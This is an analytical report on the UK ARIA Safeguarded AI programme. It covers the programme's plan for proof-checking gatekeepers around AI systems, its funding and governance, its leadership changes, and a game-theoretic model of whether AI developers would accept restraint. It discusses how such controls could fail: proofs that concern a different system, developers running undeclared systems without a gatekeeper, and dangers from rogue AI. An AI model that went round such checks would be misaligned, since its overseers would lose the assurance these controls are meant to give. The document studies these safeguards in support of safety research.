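# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a British government bet on long-horizon AI alignment research

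## What Safeguarded AI is and how the programme unfolded

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research on the model of the US defence research agency DARPA. ARIA launched it in 2024 with £59 million and plans to end it in late 2027. The programme set out to show that people can use powerful AI in safety-critical settings, such as running a power grid, with a mathematical guarantee that the chance of serious harm stays below a stated limit. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), David "davidad" Dalrymple, who designed the programme, compared the assurance he wanted with what people already expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The same announcement put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/23, so even a small improvement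 would also save a lot of money.

Dalrymple started from the limits of how developers check AI models. They estimate how often a model misbehaves from a sample of its answers to a finite set of questions (an evaluation), or they ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming). Both methods can expose faults, but Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that finding none shows rather little, because users will try prompts and combinations of models that nobody tested. *Safeguarded AI* is the first programme thesis, ARIA's term for a public statement of what a programme is betting on. In it he asked for a stronger kind of claim, that for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that the system behaves unsafely is at most some small percentage.

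To make a claim like that, someone has to describe mathematically how the system's surroundings behave (a world model) and what behaviour is acceptable (a specification). A "gatekeeper" would then let the AI act only if a checked proof showed that the risk stayed within bounds.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The programme builds on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) with 9,300 lines of code. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the work of verifying it at about 27 person-years. That is fewer than 350 lines per person per year, which largely explains why most software has no such proof. Even with a correct proof, a system can still cause harm if the specification omits that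 harm or an assumption fails in practice. ARIA concedes this in the same call and plans to pay a separate team to attack whatever the other teams verify.

A proof certificate is evidence, supplied with an answer, that a simple and trusted program can check. For instance, a program that classifies 8,051 as a composite number can output the factors 83 and 97 as its certificate, and anyone can multiply them to check the answer, however the program found them. Dalrymple's plan relies on the fact that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. He wanted to leave the search for proofs to AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. The checker would be simple enough for people to verify themselves, and it would reject any bad proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that searched for it. For an AI system that controls part of a power grid, the certificate would contain an argument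 that the system satisfies its specification when operating in the world model.

### Why the payoff was distant

For the end of the programme itself, Dalrymple promised a fairly modest proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. An AI tool or controller would beat existing operations in that domain on both performance and robustness, and full deployment there would be worth billions of pounds.

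The larger hope was that a convincing demonstration would persuade scientists around the world that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was workable. AI developers would then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems that carried such guarantees. Those systems would gradually harden society against "rogue" AI, until it became safe to release superhuman agents without the restriction. ARIA could pay for the demonstration, but the later steps depended on companies and governments it does not control.

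The payoff horizon is the time between funding research and when its results could reduce risk. Dalrymple wanted to show that the whole route would take less than fifteen years. In a diagram in a revised version of the first thesis, he put the research and development that people then thought necessary at 30 years. After a successful programme, people would think it needed 13 years, and it would actually need 10. Ten to thirteen years of further work from the end of 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2040. These figures are positions in a simplified game-theoretic model, and he did not offer them as a forecast, so they are better evidence of what he hoped to establish than of how long the work would take.

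The revised thesis also gives a shorter timescale. In it, Dalrymple distinguished ARIA's work from that of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body whose technical work feeds directly into policy. He described ARIA's focus as fundamental research that could make new approaches to safety and governance possible in three to ten years. Even three years would be around the end of the programme.

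Whether such a wait is acceptable depends on AI timelines, estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone who expects AI to do all the work of a human AI researcher by 2028, for example, has short timelines. A safeguard that matures in 2037 is of little use against a danger that arrives in 2030, though tools built along the way might still help. By late 2025 Dalrymple was citing "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as a reason for his own programme to have an impact sooner, in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

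### The people in charge

Dalrymple is a software engineer who had worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA, he had spent five years working out how mathematical approaches could make AI trustworthy. He joined ARIA as a Programme Director, a fixed-term post whose holder designs a programme, chooses its projects and may redirect them. He held the post for almost three years.

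Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who won the 2018 Turing Award, became the programme's Scientific Director in August 2024. ARIA's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), links the appointment to his research agenda, "Cautious Scientist AI", which seeks strong assurances that an AI system will not take harmful actions. Bengio and Dalrymple had also written a position paper with others on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to obtain quantitative guarantees. Bengio's role was advisory and covered the whole programme, but concentrated on machine learning and applications. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled the machine learning work and redirected the applications work. The core team that ARIA listed in October 2026 does not include Bengio, although such a list might not include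 outside advisers.

Nora Ammann took over as Programme Director in 2026, after working on the programme almost from its start. She had co-founded PIBBSS, a research initiative that applies ideas from other disciplines to questions about AI risk, and had led it since 2021. In mid-2024 she announced on the forum LessWrong, in *New executive team and board*, that she was stepping down to become Technical Specialist under Dalrymple. ARIA described the handover in *Term-limited by design* on 30 April 2026, and said elsewhere that she had already effectively been running the programme alongside him. Dalrymple stayed on as Technical Advisor. The programme's leadership therefore included nobody new, and Dalrymple had already made the main change of direction before Ammann took over.

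### The three areas and their two sets of numbers

The original plan had three technical areas, and Dalrymple aimed each at an objection he expected to hear.

The tooling area was to produce languages and software that experts who are not mathematicians could use to build models and specifications of, say, an epidemic or a power grid, together with a program for checking proofs. This was meant to answer the many people who doubt that anyone can state formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The area has come to include four kinds of work: mathematical theory, software infrastructure, the interfaces that people and AI systems use to write and review formal documents, and social questions such as who decides how much risk is acceptable.

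The machine-learning area was to adapt frontier AI to the method and produce, at least in simulation, a controller with verified safety bounds that outperformed uncertified rivals. This was meant to address the doubt that training an AI to satisfy a formal specification would cost too much to compete with ordinary AI. The applications area aimed to have an organisation keep such a system running in practice, in response to the worry that nobody would adopt one even if it worked. Dalrymple thought success in any single area would make the programme worthwhile, and success in all three would show a scalable path to safe transformative AI.

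The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, changed the numbering in May 2026. It dropped the machine-learning area, which ARIA had already cancelled, and gave that area's number to applications.

| Name | In the first thesis (2024) | In the second thesis (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling area | Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding" | Technical Area 1, "Tooling" |
| Machine-learning area | Technical Area 2, "Machine Learning" | Cancelled |
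| Applications area | Technical Area 3, "Applications" | Technical Area 2, "Applications" |

"Technical Area 2" therefore means machine learning in a document from 2025 and applications in one from late 2026. To avoid confusion, this report uses the names in the left-hand column instead of the numbers from here on.

### From the first paper to the planned end

On 23 November 2023, Dalrymple (2023) proposed in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people have the benefits of powerful AI without the harm. The document described what ARIA calls an opportunity space, a broad field of research from which it derives its programmes. The first thesis followed in February 2024.

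ARIA then committed the £59 million, to be spent over four years, and opened a first funding call of £3.5 million for the theory behind the tools. It promised applicants an answer on 10 July 2024 and later funded the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists. Dalrymple had planned to open the applications call last, but feedback on the thesis persuaded him to move it to second, so that people with real systems to run could say early what they needed. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams across the UK had funding in the applications area by April 2025.

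The tooling area had two more calls. One offered £14.2 million for software and interfaces. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists three to six teams, with 27 months for software and 30 for interfaces, and a decision after the first twelve months on whether to continue. The other call sought economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on how society could govern the technology.

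ARIA planned to give the programme's largest single award, £18 million or close to a third of the whole budget, to one non-profit organisation in the machine-learning area. In the first of the competition's two phases, it planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. ARIA cancelled the rest of the competition shortly before those proposals were due. On 28 November 2025 it published Dalrymple's explanation that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected. The £18 million was moved to the tooling area. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems such as grids and supply chains, but let the existing projects run to their scheduled end.

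In the second thesis, Ammann restated the aim for a world in which AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. ARIA now wants to build open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified code, control systems and scientific models. Ammann judged timely international agreement on the gatekeeper less likely than before and emphasised making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, and by November it was backing eight of them with £22 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. In August 2026 ARIA also folded the original opportunity space into a wider one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", without affecting active funding.

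The cybersecurity projects run until the end of November 2027 and the programme until the end of that year. Ammann dates the programme's start to mid-2024, so it will have lasted about three and a half years, slightly less than the four ARIA announced. She expects the first measurable results within that time, beginning with verified security software. But she writes that, if the programme succeeds, others will build its most consequential applications after it ends.

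## How ARIA is able to fund research with a distant payoff

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA and, in section 3, lets it give particular weight to research that could bring significant benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* to the Bill say that ARIA should get value even from its failures, because scientists pursuing an unworkable goal may come across another promising technology. This reasoning fits Safeguarded AI quite well, since its tools might be useful even if nobody builds a gatekeeper.

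The Act also limits ministers' control over ARIA. The Secretary of State can direct the agency, or veto the chair's choice of executives, only in the interests of national security. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and would then need the agreement of both Houses of Parliament.

This protection has gaps. Ministers appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on any ground the Secretary of State thinks appropriate. The Act secures ARIA's existence until 2032, five years before the earliest payoff date in Dalrymple's model, but it sets no minimum for the agency's funding, so each government decides how much it receives.

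### The budget

The government first planned to put £800 million into the new agency, according to the official notes on the Act's policy background. The Spending Review of June 2025 then promised at least £1 billion for the four years from 2026/27, as the Campaign for Science and Engineering, CaSE, reported. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ARIA's sponsor at the time, published the detailed settlement that October. DSIT (2025) planned the following sums for ARIA and for the AI Security Institute, the renamed AI Safety Institute:

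| Financial year | ARIA (£ million) | AI Security Institute (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 184 | 66 |
| 2026/27 | 220 | 60 |
| 2027/28 | 300 | 60 |
| 2028/29 | 300 | 60 |
| 2029/30 | 400 | 60 |
| Total from 2026/27 | 1,220 | 240 |

DSIT described its figures as a guide and said it would look for opportunities to give ARIA more. Even so, ARIA's share is only about 2% of the department's research budget for those four years. Safeguarded AI's total budget of £59 million is roughly what the AI Security Institute receives in one year, and less than an eighth of the £500 million or more that ARIA had committed across its programmes by the time of its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

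Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, and Matt Clifford, then its chair, explained how the agency draws its funding to MPs in September 2025, at a hearing recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). ARIA has one approved business case for the entire agency. It draws cash as it needs it, and neither the department nor the Treasury approves individual programmes. Dalrymple therefore never had to persuade the Treasury to put a value on a payoff that depended on what AI companies and foreign governments might do in the 2030s.

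### From appointing a director to stopping a project

ARIA recruits Programme Directors in batches and had hired sixteen by late 2025. Gur told the committee that the agency looks for technical depth and for independent thinkers who will change their minds. Until August 2026, a new director's first job was to define an opportunity space. ARIA wrote in a newsletter that such a space must be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential impact, and ripe for new people, ideas or money.

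The director next publishes a programme thesis and invites criticism through an online form. For Safeguarded AI, this process changed the substance of the programme as well as the order of the funding calls. In the machine-learning area, Dalrymple had at first asked for sound bounds, which are limits on risk that are certain to hold if the model of the world is right. In the revised thesis, he also accepted estimates guaranteed to become correct only in the long run, provided that training includes deliberate attempts to expose errors. He also moved the work on how society should govern the technology into the tooling area, where several academic groups could pursue it openly.

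Once the director has a thesis, they ask for a budget and the authority to launch. Gur required directors to consider the social and ethical questions first, and he approved the major funding decisions himself. The board decides how much risk the agency should take overall but is not involved in individual programmes. Gur expected to turn down at least one of the six or seven programmes planned for the following six months.

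Outside reviewers then comment on the bids, but the director recommends which teams to fund, based on how well each bid fits the thesis. Gur gave the example of a reviewer who favours the best-known scientist in a field, while the director prefers a junior researcher whose idea is closer to what the programme needs. An unusual idea can therefore be funded without a committee's support, but a mistake in the director's thesis can affect every award.

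Every quarter, directors judge whether each project is still likely to contribute. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs ARIA's programme on cheaper AI hardware, concluded within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Clifford said at the hearing that ARIA had not yet had to make larger choices about where to move money. Less than three months later, ARIA announced that it had stopped the £18 million machine-learning award.

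Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026, has changed the first step. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, published in August 2026, she announced seven spaces that ARIA had defined in advance, so that new directors can start building programmes from their first day. This should save them months, but it also moves some discretion from the directors to the centre. A new director with an idea as unusual as Dalrymple's would now have to fit it into a space that someone else had defined.

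### ARIA's three tests

ARIA asks its programmes to pursue a capability that changes what people see as possible or valuable, could "catalyse massive social and economic returns", and is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

Safeguarded AI fits the first of these because Dalrymple designed it to change the minds of people who thought quantitative safety guarantees were impossible or impractical. The economic case rests on his estimate that full deployment could later bring others billions of pounds. A successful demonstration would make that estimate more plausible, but it would not produce the gains itself.

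The requirement that ARIA's money make a difference is the hardest to judge. Dalrymple argued that very little research was going into quantitative guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. He had reported in his opportunity space document that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. Gur later described this gap to MPs as a lack of overlap between mathematicians who study verification and researchers who build AI.

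The figure is suggestive, but it probably understates how much work existed. Verification specialists often publish at their own conferences, and Dalrymple's reading list includes a competition for verifying neural networks and a survey of automated verification for systems with random behaviour. He identified the lack of a serious attempt to connect that work to frontier AI and to models of the physical world.

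Researchers may have neglected this approach because they overlooked a good idea, or because they considered it and decided it would not work. The programme is good value only in the first case, although the Act allows ARIA to take the risk in the second. ARIA was well placed to try because a company would have struggled to justify long mathematical research while its rivals sold ordinary models, and an academic group could hardly have run an £18 million engineering effort. The case that ARIA's money made a difference in 2024 is therefore fairly strong for the theory and the shared tools.

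The case is weaker for adapting frontier models to write proofs. AI companies had their own reasons to improve their models at mathematics and programming, and Dalrymple noted in 2023 that much of the exciting work combining AI with formal methods had become feasible only that year, with the latest language models. A programme that passes this test when it starts can fail it two years later.

### The division of labour with the AI Security Institute

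Britain already had a government institute working on AI safety when Dalrymple wrote his thesis, so he had to explain why the country needed another effort. He said the institute did work for policymakers, while ARIA's research was meant for three to ten years ahead. He called the two "deeply complementary" and said both were necessary.

The plan was to combine the two lines of work in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The institute was studying what safety cases for future AI might look like, and Dalrymple planned to contribute to its analysis of those based on mathematical guarantees. ARIA and the institute signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025.

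This is a sensible way to spread risk across time. The institute, which Clifford said had more than 80 machine learning researchers, can examine the models companies are releasing now, while ARIA funds methods that nobody can use yet. The arrangement works less well on short timelines, because ARIA would then have to choose between finishing the fundamental research and turning what it had into something useful sooner.

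### Three-year directors and a longer wait

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* gives a Programme Director's usual term as three years, with a possible two-year extension. Its programmes normally last three to five years. At the 2025 hearing, the MP Allison Gardner objected that although ARIA wants to open up fields that may take decades to develop, a team with three years of funding may lose it just as its equipment starts to work.

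Gur agreed that this was "one of the tensions in the agency". He expected parts of any thesis to become outdated within three to five years, so he preferred to fund one large step, look at the results and then perhaps start a second or third programme. Clifford added that if nobody else wanted to take over the work by then, ARIA would have failed. Gardner replied that she was still not reassured that ARIA was different from other funders of short projects.

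Gur had a precedent in mRNA, the technology behind several Covid-19 vaccines. DARPA funded early work on it. Evidence that it could be useful in immunology came a few years later, and its great value became clear only in the pandemic, about a decade after the early work. The example shows that a short programme can start work with a distant payoff, but it is a success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

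Safeguarded AI also needs someone to continue its work. A promising chip can attract investors, but the gatekeeper would need AI developers and governments to take it up, and they would have to want it by about the end of 2027. ARIA could fund a follow-on programme instead, but even if Ammann served the maximum five years, she would leave in 2031, six years before the earliest payoff date in Dalrymple's model.

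The 2026 handover is the first evidence of how the programme fares without its founder in charge. ARIA wrote that most organisations would want the same leader to carry an idea from its origins to its outcomes, but that its own programmes "are designed to outlive their founders". Dalrymple could in principle have stayed until about 2028, long enough to lead the programme to its end, but he handed it over before then and the work continued.

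This handover was an easy test of the fixed-term model, since both people already knew the programme from the inside and both stayed with it. ARIA has yet to find out whether an outsider would continue a predecessor's long-term bet. Ammann soon published a thesis with different priorities, so she inherited a community of researchers and a budget more than a fixed plan. ARIA would count that as a success because it wants new directors to redirect programmes, but that freedom is a risk when the payoff depends on ten or more years of steady work.

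ARIA also changed chief executives in 2026. Under the Act, a chief executive may serve at most two terms of up to five years each. ARIA chose Fisher from 314 applicants to succeed Gur. She had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had a $500 million portfolio, and had earlier started HACMS, a DARPA programme that used formal methods to protect a helicopter's software from hackers. Safeguarded AI therefore gained a chief executive who specialises in its field. The decision to cancel the machine-learning award was not hers, because ARIA had announced it before she arrived, but the move towards cybersecurity suits her experience.

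### Who can hold ARIA to account

The arrangements that let a director fund research with a distant payoff also leave outsiders with little power to question that decision. Before the law passed, MPs raised concerns about the agency's mandate, composition and accountability, according to a House of Lords briefing on the Bill. They were particularly concerned about the agency's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives people a right to ask public bodies for documents.

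Gur told the committee in 2025 that the exemption "is not a mandate to operate in secret". ARIA publishes its theses, and after a public backlash against its research on cooling the climate, it also published the proposals and contracts. It answers requests for environmental information and tells dissatisfied requesters that they can complain to the Information Commissioner. ARIA largely decides for itself what other information to release. Dalrymple had planned to keep much of the machine-learning area's research private by default for security reasons.

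ARIA's outside advisers on ethics cannot stop a project. Gur argued that a committee with a veto would become cautious and settle for what all its members could accept. For the climate programme, ARIA set up a group of independent experts who can see all the project information and raise concerns publicly at any time. A similar group could work for AI research, and it would leave the director free to decide.

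Another member, Kit Malthouse, summed up the funding arrangement to Gur and Clifford as "Send us 100 million quid, no questions asked." Clifford replied that ARIA does explain what the money is for, but confirmed that nobody has to approve it at that point. Malthouse also asked what would stop a director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur, speaking more than two years after Dalrymple had joined, said that a policy was in development.

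The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts every year and reports on them to Parliament. Clifford said that having its tolerance of risk written into law helped ARIA in its dealings with the auditors. But an audit of the accounts cannot show whether a programme was a good bet, and for that Parliament relies heavily on ARIA's own description. ARIA's annual report for 2025–26 described "pivoting elements" of Safeguarded AI to strengthen its foundations and tooling. This understated the change, which included cancelling the programme's largest award.

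More control could also make ARIA less willing to take risks. Emily Darlington, another MP on the committee, had helped to set up the Technology Strategy Board, which was also modelled on DARPA and later became Innovate UK. She said that its appetite for risk had not lasted, and asked how ARIA would avoid the same outcome. Clifford answered that Innovate UK has no governing board and no legal mandate to take risks.

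A year later, Clifford became the subject of the accountability debate. On 2 September 2026, news came out that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and intended to keep chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Two days later, Clifford decided to resign. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

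The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), whose newly formed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now sponsors ARIA, replied for the government. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. After Clifford resigned, McDonald let him remain until 6 November under stricter conditions, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. McDonald also asked officials to consider strengthening the department's conflict-of-interest rules. Because the board does not choose projects, a chair with a conflict would have had little direct control over Safeguarded AI. But under the Act the chair appoints the chief executive, who approves what the directors spend.

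## The argument that a proof of concept could make AI developers agree to restraint

ARIA cannot force AI companies to put their models behind a gatekeeper, so Dalrymple had to explain why companies and governments might choose to. In the first thesis, he called this explanation the programme's "most aspirational theory of change", meaning an account of how the programme's results could lead to the outcome he wanted.

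For the argument to work, scientists would have to believe that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is workable, that it would make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years, and that this restricted AI would produce more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime. Rivals could then settle into what Dalrymple called "a new, cooperative Nash equilibrium", a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

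On this account, a demonstration on a power grid would only need to convince developers that developing AI safely would be quicker and cheaper than they had thought. Self-interest could then keep them in an agreement. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple also planned joint workshops, research visits and working groups with other countries, particularly those whose citizens can study sensitive technology in Britain without special clearance. China is not one of those countries, although many arguments against slowing down depend on what China would do.

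### A game between two developers

An appendix to the thesis contains the model behind this argument. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose once between "safe design" and "mainstream" without knowing the other's choice. A player who chooses "safe design" uses superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, until those systems have ended the period in which a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe. A player who chooses "mainstream" builds and uses the most capable AI without such guarantees. One player wins the race, and there may be an accident, which ruins both equally.

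Dalrymple scored the outcomes on a scale where an accident is worth 0 and winning with mainstream AI, without an accident, is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose mainstream AI behaves well is worth β, which he set at 0.10. Winning with a safe design is worth α, and losing to one is worth at least 99% of α because he expected such a project to be multilateral.

The value of α depends on how long the safe route takes and what it earns on the way:

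α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Here T is the length of the wait in years, and α₀ is the fraction of unrestricted AI's value that the restricted systems yield during the wait. The discount factor, γ, is the value today of a pound due in a year. A share 1 − γ^T of the total discounted value of unrestricted AI falls within the wait, and the remaining γ^T falls after it. The restrained player gets a fraction α₀ of the first share and all of the second.

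Dalrymple set γ at 1/1.0533, or about 0.95, because the main US interest rate was 5.33% when he wrote. He put the chance of an accident at 0.6% with a safe design and 50% with mainstream AI. If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one shows restraint while the other races, the restrained player has a 5% chance of winning.

### Why restraint and racing are both stable

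In Dalrymple's worked example, the wait is 10 years and the restricted AI yields 16.9% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. At his discount rate, about 59.5% of all future value comes after the tenth year, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

If both players choose safe design, an accident is very unlikely and it hardly matters who wins, so each has an expected value of about 0.66. If both race, there is a 50% chance of an accident. If there is no accident, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.10, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

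A player who races against a restrained rival wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those wins, which is worth 0.475. The small chance that the rival wins and shares the benefits brings the total to 0.51. The restrained player gets only 0.08, from a 5% chance of winning and the tenth of the value left to a loser who survives.

| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
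|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does better by matching what it expects its rival to do. Against a rival that shows restraint, restraint yields 0.66 and racing 0.51, while against a rival that races, racing yields 0.28 and restraint 0.08. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone.

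In the model, both players prefer mutual restraint, but nothing moves them to it once a race is under way. A player loses 0.15 by breaking an agreement that the rival keeps, and about 0.20 by keeping one that the rival breaks. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a player who is at least 57% sure that the rival will also hold back. Dalrymple's claim is consistent with this, because he wrote that a consensus would *enable* players to agree.

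### What a successful programme had to change

Dalrymple paired each of his three estimates of the wait with a yield: 3% of unrestricted AI's value for the 30 years that people expected at the time, 6% for the 13 years he hoped they would expect after a successful programme, and the 16.9% of his worked example for the 10 years it would actually take. His formulas give the following payoffs for the three cases:

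| | Wait and yield | Both restrained | Racing against a restrained rival | Restrained against a racing rival | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Perception after success | 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Reality after success | 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Given the beliefs of 2024, both players prefer a race to mutual restraint. Dalrymple called this Deadlock, and even a perfectly enforced treaty would not appeal to players in it. With somewhat shorter waits, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint but each gains by breaking it. The game becomes a Stag Hunt only when the wait is shorter still.

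The perception he hoped for is only just inside that zone. Mutual restraint would be worth 0.53 and breaking it 0.50, so a player would have to be about 87% sure that the rival would hold back before doing the same. Even if the programme changed people's minds as much as he intended, a fairly suspicious developer could still have good reason to race.

The length of the wait matters much more than the income from restricted AI. With a 50% accident risk, mutual restraint is stable for waits of up to about 13 years even if restricted AI earns nothing, and a yield of 5% adds only one year. A 15-year wait would require a yield of nearly 9%, so Dalrymple's two main conditions don't quite guarantee stable restraint at their limits.

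This is awkward for a programme built around an economic demonstration. A controller that runs a power grid better than today's methods would be direct evidence that safe AI can make money. It would be much weaker evidence of how soon such systems could protect the world from rogue AI, and the model depends mostly on that date. Dalrymple needed observers to move their estimate 17 years earlier, and a success in one narrow domain might not persuade them to.

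The income condition nevertheless drew the first objection. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the newly published thesis, partly because a credible safe path could shift incentives away from a race to the bottom. One commenter doubted that anyone would accept what amounted to a "95% safety tax". Another replied, correctly, that as they understood it, the 5% applied only until the acute danger had passed. A developer that earned 5% of its potential income for ten years and all of it afterwards would lose about 38% of the discounted total. That is still a large loss for a company to accept when its rivals might give up nothing.

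### How much depends on the risk of an accident

Dalrymple called his 50% accident risk "minimally confident". He derived it from a rule for choosing a probability in complete ignorance, rather than from evidence. The rule is to pick the number that can be least far from the truth in the worst case, which is 50% if the truth could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. This is a reasonable way to avoid false precision, but the game depends on what the players themselves believe, and few developers would think their own product had an even chance of ruining everyone.

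A player who breaks an agreement almost always wins the race and gets a payoff of 1 unless there is an accident, while a player who keeps to it gets about α. If *p* is the accident risk of mainstream AI, restraint is stable when α is at least 1.01(1 − *p*). Roughly, developers will wait only if the share of value they lose by waiting is smaller than the chance that racing ends in catastrophe.

For restricted AI that yields 5%, the longest wait at which mutual restraint is still stable is as follows:

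| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 5.33% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74 years | 14 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 23 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 2 years | 1 year |

At Dalrymple's discount rate, a player who puts the risk at 50% would tolerate a wait of 14 years. The tolerable wait falls to about 4 years at a risk of 20%, about 2 years at 10%, and ten months at 5%. The two players may also disagree about the risk, and because mutual restraint requires both of them, it can last only as long as the less worried one is willing to wait.

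The perception Dalrymple hoped to create supports restraint only if developers put the accident risk at 47% or more. Even in his "reality" case, they would have to put it above 34%. Below that level, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dalrymple published a chart of how the payoffs change with accident risk, but for it he switched from a discount rate of 5.33%, which he had chosen to represent large investors, to a "distant future" rate of 1%. At 1%, restraint becomes stable at an accident risk of about 9%, and above about 90% a player should hold back whatever the rival does. The chart therefore makes the argument look much stronger than it is at 5.33%. A government that plans for future generations might use a rate near 1%, but a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres probably would not.

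In a later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a similar game in which two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. They drew on surveys of AI researchers to put the catastrophic risk of racing at 15%. In Dalrymple's model, that risk allows a wait of about three years, far short of the 10 to 13 years he had in mind.

Roussel and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a pause can be in a state's own interest, because their model allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. Dalrymple's scale makes this hard to represent because it rates a year in which restricted AI earned nothing as just as bad as a year after the catastrophe, although in the first case everyone is alive and the ordinary economy carries on. His model therefore exaggerates how bad it is to wait.

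The correction can be large. Suppose a catastrophe is as much worse than earning nothing from AI as winning is better. With a 20% accident risk and a 5% yield, the longest tolerable wait rises from about 4 years to about 10. With a 10% risk, it rises from 2 years to 4. The case for restraint holds at more ordinary estimates of the risk if developers regard a catastrophe as much worse than lost profits, which seems right for governments and should be right for companies too.

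*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the players more pessimistically. It models each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that slows down to improve safety therefore loses security if its opponent keeps racing, which makes the contest a Prisoner's Dilemma. This result follows almost directly from leaving catastrophe out of what the countries try to maximise, and Dalrymple's model gives the same result when the accident risk is zero. A successful grid controller would provide little evidence about which model better describes governments and boards.

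### More players, secret work and second chances

Dalrymple said that the simplest two-player game contains the crucial considerations. It does contain the basic conflict between safety and speed, but some of what he left out directly affects whether an agreement could last.

Trust is harder with more developers. Suppose there are six, and one of them breaking the agreement is enough to restart the race. Each developer then has to trust five others. Under the hoped-for perception, it needs 87% confidence that all five will comply. If the payoffs stay the same and the five decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to comply. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. The LessWrong commenter who objected to the safety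 tax also thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement.

Unequal players cause a different problem. When Roussel and colleagues gave one state a lead, they found cases in which the leader prefers to pause but the state behind prefers to race, because it sees a chance to overtake. This can't happen in Dalrymple's game because his players are identical. Near-equality doesn't offer protection either, since Roussel and colleagues found that the temptation to cut corners was greatest when the two states were almost level.

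An agreement is also of little use if nobody can check who is keeping it. Dalrymple intended the programme's tooling area to become a platform where developers could check proof certificates from each other's AI systems to confirm that the systems complied with international rules. This was one reason he wanted the tools to be open source. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the position paper he wrote with Bengio and others, similarly argues that people who do not trust each other could still trust such checks, and that the checks are critical to cooperation between countries.

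A valid certificate shows that one particular system meets its specification, but the developer could be running another system elsewhere without a gatekeeper. A related difficulty, which Ammann raised in the second thesis, is that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof concerns the system in front of them and not a different one. Proofs could make it easier to show that a declared system is safe, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared ones, perhaps by monitoring data centres and chips.

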